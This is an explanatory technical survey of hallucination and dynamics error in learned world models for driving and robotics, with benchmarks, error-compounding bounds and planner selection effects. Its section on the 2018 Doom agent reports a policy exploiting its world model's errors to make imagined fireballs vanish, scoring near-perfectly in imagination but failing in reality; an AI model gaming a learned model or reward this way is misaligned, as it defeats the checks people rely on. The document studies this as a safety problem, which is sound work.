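# Hallucination and dynamics error in learned world models as a safety problem

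## What a learned world model is and how it judges actions

A learned world model is a machine-learning system that predicts how an environment will change, given its current state and an action. A self-driving car can use one to predict the road scene a few seconds after a lane change, and a robot arm can use one to predict where a cup will end up after a push. Other software uses these predictions to choose actions, or to train or test control programs. An error in the model can therefore cause a physical accident. For example, if a car's model wrongly predicts an empty road, the car may go ahead with a manoeuvre that ends in a collision. Thin training data, limited sensors or a badly chosen training objective can cause such errors without any attacker being involved.

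In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and try out actions in it before acting (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief). Jürgen Schmidhuber and others argued from 1990 for training neural networks to do the same. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber built an agent in which one network compressed incoming images and another predicted the next compressed state. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *World Models*, place this step near the start of modern research on world models.

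Researchers do not use the term "world model" consistently. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which can generate a future step by step, from implicit ones, where a network has learned some regularities of the world but has no separate function for predicting the next state. The safety questions mostly concern explicit models, because a planner or a test can query them directly.

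Unlike an ordinary video generator, a world model predicts what will follow from a given action. A University of York article on world models and safe autonomy, drawing on Judea Pearl's work on causation, distinguishes predicting what is likely from predicting what would follow a deliberate change. For example, in recorded driving, drivers who hold their speed towards a crossing usually do so because the crossing is clear. A model that learns only this correlation could treat holding speed as a sign that the crossing is clear, and so predict a clear crossing even when the car is heading towards a pedestrian.

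### From observations to a predicted future

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field's safety literature, give a definition with two parts. At each time step t the machine receives an observation oₜ, such as a camera image, and takes an action aₜ. It has no direct access to the true state of the world, which would include the cyclist hidden behind a van. It has only its history hₜ, meaning all observations so far and all earlier actions. An encoder e turns this history into a compact internal code, the latent state zₜ:

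zₜ = e(hₜ)

The other part predicts what follows an action:

p(zₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ, cₜ, dₜ | zₜ, aₜ)

This expression is the probability of the quantities before the vertical bar, given the latent state and action after it. Those quantities are the next latent state, the next observation, a reward r for progress on the task, a safety cost c, and a signal d for events such as the end of the episode. Many models predict only some of them.

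The model generates a rollout by repeatedly predicting one step and using that prediction, together with the next action, to predict the following step, so errors can compound. Oh reserves the word "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for what the model generates, though driving researchers also call a vehicle's planned path a trajectory. Because the prediction is a probability distribution, sampling from it several times yields different futures for the same action.

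The latent state is a summary that leaves out some information. Wang and colleagues note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the machine needs to choose safely. In their hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle that has passed out of view. If the latent state no longer includes the obstacle's position, the model may predict a clear path even if it predicts motion accurately.

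### Three common designs

Latent recurrent models do most of their predicting in the compressed code. The best-known line is Dreamer, which began with *Dream to Control* (2019) and reached its third generation in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025). A recurrent network keeps a memory of past latent states and actions. A dynamics predictor uses only that memory to estimate the next latent state before the new image arrives. The encoder then computes the latent state using the image as well, and training brings the two closer together. After training, the predictor can run without images, so long series of rollouts take little compute. The drawback for safety is that an engineer cannot easily see whether the code has kept a detail such as a pedestrian.

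A video diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted data, and generates a video by starting from noise and removing it in steps. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison team built one that takes the current camera frame and a planned path for the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose actions are being chosen) and generates a clip of 25 frames. The newest Dreamer, Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), also uses diffusion. An updated edition of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its world model as a diffusion model over compressed video, with the formula p(zₜ | zₜ₋c, …, zₜ₋₁, aₜ), where c is the number of past frames in view. The overview says that diffusion makes the model more expressive but slower to sample from. Anyone can look at the generated video, which helps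 with inspection, but a scene can look right and still have the wrong physics or the wrong response to the action.

Object and occupancy models predict geometry. OccWorld, an occupancy model for driving, predicts which parts of the surrounding three-dimensional space will be filled. Object-centred models keep separate information for each object. For example, *FOCUS*, a model for robot manipulation, extracts a latent code for each object from the overall state and decodes it separately. A program can check such output for collisions fairly directly by testing whether the planned path runs through filled space. The check depends on accurate detection and tracking, and Wang and colleagues list rare and hidden objects among the things these models may miss. Real systems often mix designs, for instance by adding an occupancy output to a latent model.

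### How a prediction becomes a decision

In planning, the model runs while the machine operates. A planner is a program that compares candidate action sequences and selects one. The Wisconsin system shows the procedure in full. Driving programs propose several paths, the world model generates one video for each from the same starting frame, and a reward function scores every video:

R = S × (w₁·TTC + w₂·P + w₃·C) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

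S is a safety gate whose value drops if the video contains a collision, and drops more the earlier the collision happens. TTC measures how long the vehicle keeps a safe clearance, P measures appropriate progress, and C measures comfort. All four lie between 0 and 1, and the w's are weights. The system chooses the path with the highest R.

An example with invented numbers and equal weights shows how the planner's choice depends on the generated video. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step into the road. Braking scores S = 1, TTC = 1, P = 0.4 and C = 0.6, which gives R = 0.67. Holding speed scores P = 1 and C = 1. If the video shows the impact, S might fall to 0.1 and TTC to 0.2, which gives R = 0.07, so the planner brakes. If the video wrongly shows the pedestrian staying on the kerb, S and TTC are both 1, which gives R = 1.0, so the planner holds speed and hits the pedestrian, even though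 the scoring rule works as designed.

A safety filter evaluates only one proposed action. It examines the predicted outcome and substitutes another action, such as stopping, if the outcome fails a safety test. The test may be a simple check for predicted contact or a Hamilton–Jacobi safety value, a number from control theory that indicates whether failure is still avoidable from a given state. Using more prediction does not necessarily improve safety. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports experiments in which agents built on language models received risk forecasts from a world model, and safety did not rise steadily as the role of the forecasts grew.

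A world model can also influence actions earlier, by supplying imagined experience to train a policy, the function that maps the machine's current state to an action. In Dreamer's third generation, a network called the actor proposes actions inside rollouts and a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. The actor adjusts towards actions with better estimates. In operation, it selects actions from the current latent state without lookahead. Developers train policies this way because practice on a real robot can be slow and dangerous, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* gives the same reason for learning from recorded data alone. But a policy trained in a simulated world where wet roads grip like dry ones keeps the behaviour it learned there, and no rollout is run to check its actions before it takes them.

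The remaining use is testing, in which developers place a policy inside the world model, let it act, and count the predicted crashes. The test can be closed-loop, meaning that each action changes what the policy observes next, whereas recorded video doesn't respond to actions. Zhang and colleagues describe how a test can miss the model's errors when developers use the same model for training. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a vehicle may learn to drive too fast and still score well, because the test contains the same mistake. Wang and colleagues say the value of such a test depends on how independent the model is of the policy, and on whether the simulated conditions cover those the policy will meet.

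### Error and uncertainty

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, use "hallucination", a term borrowed from research on language models, for output that is fluent and visually plausible but does not match reality. Dynamics error is the gap between the next state the model predicts and the one that actually follows the action. The two can occur together or separately. A rollout that dissolves into grey blur has a large dynamics error but is not a hallucination, because it does not look like a real future. A model that inserts a non-existent wall while encoding the present scene has hallucinated before predicting any motion. If a model predicts that a car will stop in 20 metres when it needs 26, that is a dynamics error, and it may also be a hallucination if the model generates a convincing video of the car stopping in time.

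Papers also differ on what counts as hallucination. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for invented objects and relations, and puts broken physical laws under a separate heading, "rule violation". Hansen and Wang's broader sense also includes physically impossible events, which makes it more useful when the concern is whether a human or machine decision-maker will accept a false prediction as true.

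A prediction can also fail because the outcome is random. A pedestrian at the kerb may cross or wait, and no camera image can determine which. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty, and a good model should assign probability to both outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, such as how a tram behaves in snow when the training data contain no snow. More data of the right kind would reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not make the pedestrian's choice certain.

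Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Sampling many futures from a single model is less reliable, because the spread of the samples mixes epistemic uncertainty with randomness in the environment and can be too small. If a model was trained on recordings that almost never contain a crash, twenty sampled futures may all end safely, but this is poor evidence that the action is safe.

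### False-safe predictions and false alarms

The errors that matter most for safety are those that change whether the model judges an action safe. A false-safe prediction marks a harmful action as safe, while a false alarm predicts harm from a safe action. In driving, two rates measure these errors. Collision recall is the share of real collisions that the model predicts, and the false collision rate is the share of collision-free situations in which it predicts a collision.

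A false-safe prediction can cause irreversible injury or death, while a false alarm usually causes only a needless stop or a slower route. But hard braking for a phantom obstacle can cause a rear-end crash, and operators may switch off a filter that constantly interrupts them.

The trade-off is harder when collisions are rare. Suppose one situation in 10,000 ends in a collision, and a model has a collision recall of 60% and a false collision rate of 5%. It misses four collisions in ten and raises about 500 false alarms for every collision that occurs, so its precision, the share of warnings that are correct, is about 0.1%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects danger, because a model that always predicted "safe" would be right 99.99% of the time and never prevent a collision.

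The phrase "predictive safety illusion" describes a false-safe prediction that people or machines accept as grounds for acting, but it is not an established technical term. The nearest named idea is Zhang and colleagues' "Visual Plausibility Trap", in which a persuasive picture hides missing geometry or physics. They warn people against mistaking realism for reliability. A planner can make the same error without a picture if the predicted safety cost in its latent rollout is wrongly zero.

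Researchers disagree about where these errors come from and what to do about them. Hansen and Wang trace hallucination mainly to coverage, meaning how densely the training data sample the states and actions for which the model will have to make predictions, and propose better data as the remedy. Others hold that predicting video does not by itself teach a model physics, however much video there is. A third, more defensive group accepts that errors will remain and treats the model's epistemic uncertainty as a danger in its own right, to be avoided like an obstacle. A fourth relies on checking predictions against what the sensors then observe and correcting course when the two differ. These positions can be combined, but they lead to different expectations about whether driving world models foresee collisions, which measurements of a model track danger, and whether a good result inside a learned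 simulator is evidence of safety outside it.

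## The kinds of error world models make

Hansen and Wang classify a world model's hallucinations by where the error enters as the model turns camera images into a predicted future. In a perceptual hallucination, the model encodes the present scene wrongly before it predicts anything. In an action-marginalized hallucination, the predicted future barely changes when the action does. In a scene-diverging hallucination, a rollout becomes physically implausible, such as when an object jumps from one place to another. Each stage of the model uses the output of the stage before, so a wrongly encoded scene corrupts everything that follows, and an engineer has to know where an error began to fix it.

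### Scenes that are wrong before any prediction

In Hansen and Wang's example of a perceptual hallucination, a model is shown a maze that was not in its training data. It reconstructs the maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze it was trained on. This happens because the encoder and decoder learn a limited set of scenes and reconstruct an unfamiliar image as the closest match. The rest of the model then predicts movement through the wrong maze, possibly with great accuracy. A driving model could make the same error by reconstructing an unusual junction as an ordinary crossroads.

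Developers can look for this error without generating a rollout by encoding an image, decoding it and comparing the result with the original. In Hansen and Wang's model, the average reconstruction score fell from 38 decibels on ten familiar tasks to 17 on ten unfamiliar ones. The score measures pixel agreement on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of that size corresponds to a more than hundredfold rise in squared pixel error. But it doesn't measure how often the error matters for safety. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels, so a reconstruction could leave one out and still score well.

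### Futures that ignore the action

A world model might generate nearly the same video whether the car is supposed to brake or hold its speed. Both videos could look realistic, but a planner couldn't decide whether to brake by comparing them.

Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling actions. They take a batch of recorded moments and have the model predict one step ahead from the true past and the recorded action. Then they swap the actions around within the batch, so that most moments carry an action from somewhere else, and measure the prediction error again:

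shuffle ratio = error with shuffled actions / error with recorded actions

If the model uses the action, a wrong action should make its prediction worse and raise the ratio well above 1. If the error only rises from 0.020 to 0.021, the ratio is 1.05, and the action has made almost no difference. Hansen and Wang count the action as ignored when the ratio is below 1.1. Their base model averaged 1.12 on the ten unfamiliar tasks, just above that threshold.

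The ratio can be low even when the model responds to actions, either because the actions in the batch resemble one another or because nothing the machine does at that moment has much effect. A high ratio shows that the model responds to the action, but not that it responds correctly. The same limit applies to a similar measure in *OnlyAct* (2026), which subtracts the model's image accuracy under other actions from its accuracy under the commanded one. A score of zero means the action had no effect.

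A steering sweep, which varies only the steering input, also checks whether the predicted scene moves in the right direction. *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (2026) ran this test on 40 driving scenes, keeping the model's random noise fixed and measuring how far the predicted scene moved sideways. The rank correlation between steering and movement, which would be +1 if more steering always produced more movement, was +0.81 for a diffusion model and −0.18 for a simpler regression model. The diffusion model's scene moved the right way in all 18 cases where the movement was large enough to detect, but steering had no detectable effect in the other 22.

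### How well driving models follow commands

*Vista* (2024), which introduced a widely used video model for driving, claimed that the model's action control carries over to unseen scenes. Later that year, *ACT-Bench* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open test of this claim. The test used 2,286 pairs, each combining a short clip from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with a commanded path from one of nine categories, such as curving left, stopping or accelerating. The world model continued each clip for 4.4 seconds under the commanded path. A separate classifier then identified the manoeuvre in the generated video, and the researchers counted how often it matched the command.

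Vista matched the command 30.72% of the time, and Terra, a model that Arai and colleagues built, matched it 44.11% of the time. About 24% of the commands were to drive straight at a constant speed, so Vista's result is not far above what a model would get by always doing that. The two models are harder to compare with each other because Vista accepts one command for every 22 frames it generates, while Terra accepts one per frame. The classifier was about 94% accurate on real video and could be less accurate on generated video.

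Vista did worst on curves, where it tended to generate nearly straight paths. The average distance between commanded and generated paths doesn't fully show this. On left curves, Vista's average distance was slightly smaller than Terra's (3.59 against 3.82), even though Terra was the model that turned.

Arai and colleagues also found an error that does not quite fit Hansen and Wang's classification. When they instructed the ego vehicle to slow down and stop behind another car, the car in front stopped as well. They call this "causal misalignment". The model responded to the action, but the action also affected a vehicle it should not control. If the same thing happened with acceleration, the car in front would speed up too, and the predicted gap would stay safe.

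ACT-Bench measures how the ego vehicle appears to move, and a model can get this right while the surroundings respond wrongly. Feng and Ao (2026), in *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene*, tested five released models for this problem: Vista, DrivingWorld, Epona, GEM and Orbis 2. No recording exists of what would have happened if the car had driven differently, so Feng and Ao retimed recorded drives. At half speed, the car would have been at step 24 where it really was at step 12, so the image and laser distances recorded at step 12 show what the model should predict at step 24 for everything stationary.

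Their measure, the scene response α, is the share of the real change in distance that the model reproduces:

α = Σ(Δd̂ · Δd) / Σ(Δd)²

Here Δd is how much the distance to a point truly differs between two speeds, Δd̂ is the difference the model predicts, and the sums run over many nearby points. Suppose a parked car would be 10 metres away at the recorded speed and 16 metres away at half speed. A model that puts it at 10 and 11.2 metres has reproduced 1.2 metres of the 6-metre difference, so α is 0.2. Real video scores about 0.7 instead of 1 because the software that estimates distance from images compresses depth.

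At half speed, none of the five models scored above 0.23, and Vista scored close to zero. At one and a half times the recorded speed, none scored above 0.16. So when the plan is to go faster, these models greatly underestimate how much closer obstacles will get, which is the dangerous direction of error. Feng and Ao report that the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle in the car's path fails in the same way. They also tested a sideways shift of 0.54 metres, using the second camera of a stereo pair as the correct answer. Again no model scored above 0.23, while real video scored 0.99.

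A common score does not detect this failure. Orbis 2's developers measure the distance between the commanded path and the path recovered from the video, but they first rescale the recovered path to fit the commanded one, which removes any difference in speed. Feng and Ao made real videos that followed a speed command to different degrees, from not at all to fully. The rescaled error did not fall as the videos followed the command more closely, but the error without rescaling fell from 4.6 metres to 0.5.

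The models respond so weakly because they can predict recorded video well without using the command. In ordinary driving, a car's recent speed largely determines its speed over the next two seconds or so. Feng and Ao found that DrivingWorld was taking the motion from the past images and hardly using the command. When they gave it real past frames from a half-speed drive, its scene response rose from 0.19 to 0.61, and it stayed at 0.61 when they changed the command back to the recorded speed. Further training on retimed drives helped, but recovered at most half of the real response. This suggests that, at least for this kind of error, the way a command enters the model matters as well as the amount of data. Feng and Ao's tests do not cover turns or the reactions of other drivers.

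*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, a 2026 paper from Purdue University and Bosch, compared two driving models with a simulator that could supply the true outcome of an alternative action. Neither model's direct predictions matched that outcome.

Occupancy models, which predict filled space instead of pictures, use the action more, but they become less accurate when the manoeuvre is unusual. In *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Bae and Kim (2026) substituted 1,350 alternative paths into 150 recorded scenes and sorted the paths by how closely they resembled those in the training data. They scored each model on the overlap between predicted and correct occupied space, averaged over object types. I²-World, the strongest existing model in this test, scored 34.8 on common paths and 23.1 on the most unusual ones. Every learned model became less accurate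 when given the wrong path, so all of them used the action to some extent.

Bae and Kim's own model, ReCast, which has the geometry of the vehicle's motion built in, scored 31.1 on the unusual paths. But a simple program that shifted the last observed scene to the new viewpoint, with no learning or traffic prediction, scored 35.9. The test favours such a program because Bae and Kim produced the correct answers by shifting the recorded future in a similar way. Even so, the learned models made errors on a part of the problem that basic geometry can solve.

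The percentages and scores from these tests are not comparable with one another. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) gives the same warning about action tests in general, because benchmarks use different commands and different ways of entering them.

### Rollouts that diverge

Hansen and Wang use "scene-diverging" only for physically implausible events, not for the usual build-up of small errors. In their example from the video game Pong, a player scores and the ball teleports back into play. In driving, the equivalent might be a cyclist who disappears behind a van and never comes out. Predicting a near miss when there would really be a crash can also be an error of this kind.

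To detect divergence automatically, Hansen and Wang compare a rollout with a crude prediction that repeats the last real frame. If the rollout is no closer to the true video than the frozen frame is, they label it divergent. This rule catches rollouts that are badly wrong overall, but it can miss the events in their definition. A teleporting ball changes very few pixels, so a rollout that gets the rest of the scene right would still be closer to the true video than the frozen frame is.

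### Fault categories in the 2025 review

The broadest attempt to catalogue visible faults comes from researchers at Pisa, Huawei, Munich and other institutions. Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, ran a range of models, inspected the output and sorted the faults, which they call "pathologies", into categories. For generated scenes there are five:

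- Visual quality covers blurred regions and deformed objects, such as a misshapen truck in a video from MagicDriveDiT.
- Temporal consistency covers things that appear, vanish or change identity. In a video from Open-Sora Plan, a blue car suddenly emerges from the back of a truck.
- Traffic adherence covers breaches of traffic rules. Cosmos generated a truck crossing a road while the signal changed inconsistently from red to green.
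- Physical conformity covers impossible motion and broken gravity. Vista generated a car that abruptly changed direction between frames, and traffic lights floating in the air.
- Condition consistency covers failure to follow the instruction. Told to take a red object out of a pot and put it on a burner, the robot model This&That showed only the lid moving to the burner.

These categories describe what is wrong in the finished video, so they do not correspond exactly to the stages where errors arise. For example, a misshapen truck could come from poor encoding or from a rollout that degraded over time.

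Baraldi and colleagues tested six scene models. Three driving models (Panacea, Vista and MagicDriveDiT) and two general video models (Cosmos and Open-Sora Plan) generated driving scenes from nuScenes, and This&That generated 100 scenes of robot manipulation. The researchers used two automated judges to score the videos from 1 to 4, where 4 means realistic, and did not count faults. VideoScore, a model trained to rate generated video, scored visual quality, temporal consistency and condition consistency. Qwen-72B, a general model that handles images and text, scored physics and traffic rules.

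| Model | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Condition consistency | Physical conformity | Traffic adherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicDriveDiT | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Panacea | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Cosmos | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| This&That | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | – | 2.5 |
| Open-Sora Plan | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
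| Vista | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Every model averaged below 3, and temporal consistency was each model's weakest category, tied with traffic adherence for Vista. The ranking is less informative because the averages are close together and the models generated videos of different lengths from different inputs. Panacea had to produce only eight frames, which gave errors little time to build up. Baraldi and colleagues say that human annotation is still the most reliable way to assess these faults.

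The condition consistency scores are especially easy to misread. Vista's respectable-looking 3.1 and its 31% match rate on ACT-Bench measure different things. The 3.1 comes from VideoScore, which rates whether a video fits a text description. A video can fit the description of a busy street even if the car drives the wrong way down it.

The review has four categories for models that output control actions. Condition consistency means carrying out the instruction, and physical conformity means avoiding collisions. Grasp consistency applies only to robots and means gripping the object properly. Traffic adherence applies only to driving and means staying in the correct lane and direction. The driving models were MILE, CTG++ and LCTGen. In the published examples, one vehicle under MILE's control hits another and one crosses into the oncoming lane, but Baraldi and colleagues give no failure rates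 for the three models.

They do give success rates for three robot systems in simulation, on example tasks and on new instructions:

| System | Tasks | Moved the correct object | Object reached the target | Grasped the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 288 examples | 47.9% | 16.0% | 46.5% |
| Octo | 75 new | 16% | 0% | 9.3% |
| RT-1-X | 119 examples | 16.5% | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| RT-1-X | 75 new | 29.3% | 4% | 14.7% |
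| RoboGen | 4 examples | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| RoboGen | 7 new | 100% | 71% | 14% |

RoboGen broke the physical conformity rule in five of its eleven tasks (45.5%), often several times in one task. The rate for Octo and RT-1-X was 5%.

These results are weak evidence about hallucination. Octo and RT-1-X take an image and an instruction and output a movement, without first predicting what the movement will do, so most researchers would call them policies. Baraldi and colleagues include them because they count control signals as a form of prediction. When Octo drops a cup, the cause may be poor control, and there is no predicted outcome to compare with the real one.

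### What a human viewer can see

A person watching a generated video can usually spot a floating traffic light or a car that appears from nowhere, if the object is large enough and the person is looking at it. Perceptual errors are harder to notice. If a model generates the wrong maze, for example, it still looks like a normal maze, and a viewer would need to compare it with the real one to see the error.

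Action-ignoring errors are very hard to see in a single video, because the video may be realistic for some other action. Comparing two videos with different commands helps when the model has ignored the command completely, but it helps less when the model has responded by a fifth of the right amount. Few people can judge by eye how far away a parked car should be after two seconds at half speed. The lead car that stops for no reason in ACT-Bench also looks like ordinary traffic unless the viewer knows what it would otherwise have done.

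Good pictures are therefore weak evidence that a model responds properly to actions. *WorldExam* (2026), a benchmark for video world models, found that high visual quality and obedience to explicit instructions did not guarantee that the scene would react correctly. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a trade-off between attractive images and physically reliable motion in results from the driving benchmark DrivingGen. Even three-dimensional occupancy forecasts, which leave out lighting and texture, can be hard to judge by eye. Bae and Kim found that the models' forecasts looked much alike on all but the most unusual paths, although their scores differed. They could not explain the difference by looking at the output, so they turned to swapping the actions.

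## How a wrong prediction gets an unsafe action approved

A driving model could place a parked car 10 centimetres too far to the left in every frame without affecting any decision. But if the error grew during a rollout until a blocked lane looked clear, a planner would prefer that lane, which could cause a collision. By the time new camera images showed the mistake, the moving car might be too close to the obstacle to stop.

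### How small errors compound

An error in one step of a rollout affects the next step more in some situations than in others. If a robot pushes a cup in the middle of a table, a one-centimetre error in the starting position leads to an error of about a centimetre in the final position. If the cup is near the edge, the same error can make the model wrong about whether the cup falls.

The Lipschitz constant, L, puts a number on this sensitivity. If the machine takes the same action from two slightly different states, the gap between them one step later is at most L times what it was. The one-step error, e, is the most that the model can get wrong in a single step. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), combines the two in a short proof. Let Eₖ be the gap between the predicted and the true state after k steps, starting from zero. In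 the next step, the model adds a new error of at most e, and the environment multiplies the old gap by at most L:

Eₖ₊₁ ≤ e + L·Eₖ

The gap is therefore at most e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. After H steps, the sum is:

error ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = e(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

The shorter form on the right applies unless L is exactly 1, in which case the errors simply add up to eH.

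Suppose a driving model predicts a pedestrian's position in steps of 0.1 seconds, with an error of up to 5 centimetres per step. After 20 steps, or two seconds, the bound on the total error is 1 metre if L is 1, and about 2.9 metres if L is 1.1. An error of 2.9 metres is enough for the model to predict that a pedestrian will be on the pavement when they will be in the middle of the lane. With L at 1.1, the bound also grows faster with each step, from 0.8 metres after ten steps to 8.2 metres after 30.

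The result depends heavily on L. If L were 1.2, the bound after 20 steps would be 9.3 metres. If it were 0.9, the error could not exceed half a metre, however long the rollout. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes values above 1 as the norm in chaotic systems and in robot tasks that involve a lot of contact.

Versions of the bound differ in whether L describes the real environment or the learned model. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contains an early version for models that predict probabilities. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses the learned model's constant, and a theorem in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the smaller of the two. A developer can therefore tighten the bound by making the model less sensitive, but a model too smooth to represent a cup falling off a table will make larger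 one-step errors.

The formula gives a worst case. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) points out that such bounds do not account for errors that cancel out, so real errors may be much smaller. But real errors can also exceed the bound a developer calculates, because e has to hold for every state the rollout reaches, and developers usually measure one-step error on recorded data. A rollout that has drifted may reach states unlike any in the recordings, where the model is less accurate. Estimating L has a similar problem, and *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) warns that an estimate below 1 on measured data does not guarantee that errors will stay small.

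In practice, how fast errors grow depends on the model's design. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which introduced a world model for quadrotor drones, measured how much each further prediction step added to the error in the drone's position and orientation. Around the 30th step, the error grew by about 0.14 per step for a model that predicted the drone's state directly, and by about 0.06 for SkyJEPA's model, which predicts in a latent code.

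*Beyond Myopic World Models* proposes predicting a distant state directly instead of step by step. This gives a tighter bound if the direct prediction's error is small enough. But the end state alone isn't sufficient for collision checking, because it doesn't show what the vehicle might have hit on the way.

### Why planners choose overrated actions

Prediction errors grow as they compound, but they do not necessarily become more optimistic. Some errors place a pedestrian too close and cause false alarms, while others place the pedestrian too far away and make an unsafe action look safe. Planning favors the optimistic errors because the planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome, and an action can look best either because it is good or because the model overrates it.

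Suppose a planner compares 50 equally good candidates, and the model's score for each contains an independent Gaussian error with mean zero. The errors average out across the 50 candidates, but the planner chooses the highest score, which on average is too high by about 2.25 standard deviations of the error. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The average overestimate is 1.54 standard deviations with ten candidates and 3.24 with 1,000, so it grows slowly as the search widens, but it doubles if the model's errors double in size. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the overestimate as σ√(2 log N) for N candidates and errors with standard deviation σ. This is somewhat too high for small N, giving 2.80σ for 50 candidates.

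The effect can defeat a safety check. Suppose a car must pass a cyclist with at least 1 metre of clearance, but all 50 candidate paths would actually leave only 0.5 metres. The model's clearance predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Any one path has a 16% chance of wrongly passing the check, but the path with the largest predicted clearance passes more than 99.9% of the time, with an average predicted clearance of about 1.6 metres. An engineer who measured the check's error rate on randomly chosen paths would greatly underestimate how often it fails on the paths the planner selects.

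Real errors are not fully independent, because similar paths lead to similar predictions. Jia and colleagues note that an error shared by all candidates doesn't affect which one the planner chooses. Such an error can still be dangerous. If the model leaves the cyclist out of every rollout, all 50 paths look safe, and the planner is likely to choose the fastest. Selection also matters less when the candidates differ greatly in quality, since a small error can't make a terrible path look better than a good one.

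### The agent that exploited its imagined game

The agent in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) is the best-known early example of a policy exploiting a model's errors. It was trained for a scenario in the video game Doom where monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained a world model on the recordings, and then trained the agent entirely inside the model.

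In early experiments, the agent found movements that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent could move in a way that made it disappear. These movements did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that the agent was visiting states far from the training data, where the model was wrong. The agent also received the model's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the model.

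Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the model samples from its possible futures. At a very low temperature, the model kept to one kind of future, in which the monsters never shot, whatever the agent did. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and then ran each one 100 times in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
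|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

The agents with almost perfect scores in the imagined game did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Adding randomness to the imagined game made their tricks unreliable, and at a temperature of 1.15 the agent had to learn to dodge in ways that also worked in the real game. At 1.30, the imagined game was so difficult that the agent learned less.

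Raising the temperature has limits as a safety measure. Scores at the best temperature varied widely, with an average of 1,092 and a standard deviation of 556. Ha and Schmidhuber also had to compare scores in the real game to find the best temperature. This is harmless in Doom, but a car's policies would have to be tested on the road, where a bad one could cause a crash. A higher temperature also adds randomness everywhere, including where the model was already accurate. Later methods instead penalise actions for which the model is uncertain.

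Exploitation can also make the model's future training data less useful. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues describe a cycle in which hallucinated rollouts mislead the policy into exploring uninformative parts of the environment, and the resulting data do little to correct the model.

### How often exploitation happens

In theory, exploitation is very hard to rule out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, defines it as a disagreement about which of two policies is better. If J is a policy's expected total reward, a model is exploitable when there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

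J_model(π) > J_model(π′), but J_real(π′) > J_real(π)

If a machine can choose from all possible policies, including ones that change over time, every model is provably exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. Limiting the machine to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety either. However, a model counts as exploitable if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, even if the difference in reward is tiny and no planner would ever find that pair. It is also possible to derive a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur.

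Jia and colleagues measured the problem in simulated robot tasks. Their planners receive an image of the goal, such as an open door, and search for the action sequence whose predicted final image is closest to it. Such a planner can fail because it never tries a good action, or because the model makes a bad action look better than a good one. To tell these failures apart, the researchers took an action sequence known to work and calculated the score the planner would have given it.

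In PushT, a task in which the machine pushes a T-shaped block into position, most failures were due to the search. In one set of tests, the planner would have ranked the known solution above every recorded candidate in 17 of 20 failures, but the search hadn't tried it. In Metaworld, a collection of robot-arm tasks, the planner never ranked the known solution first. In one case, the model predicted that an action would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

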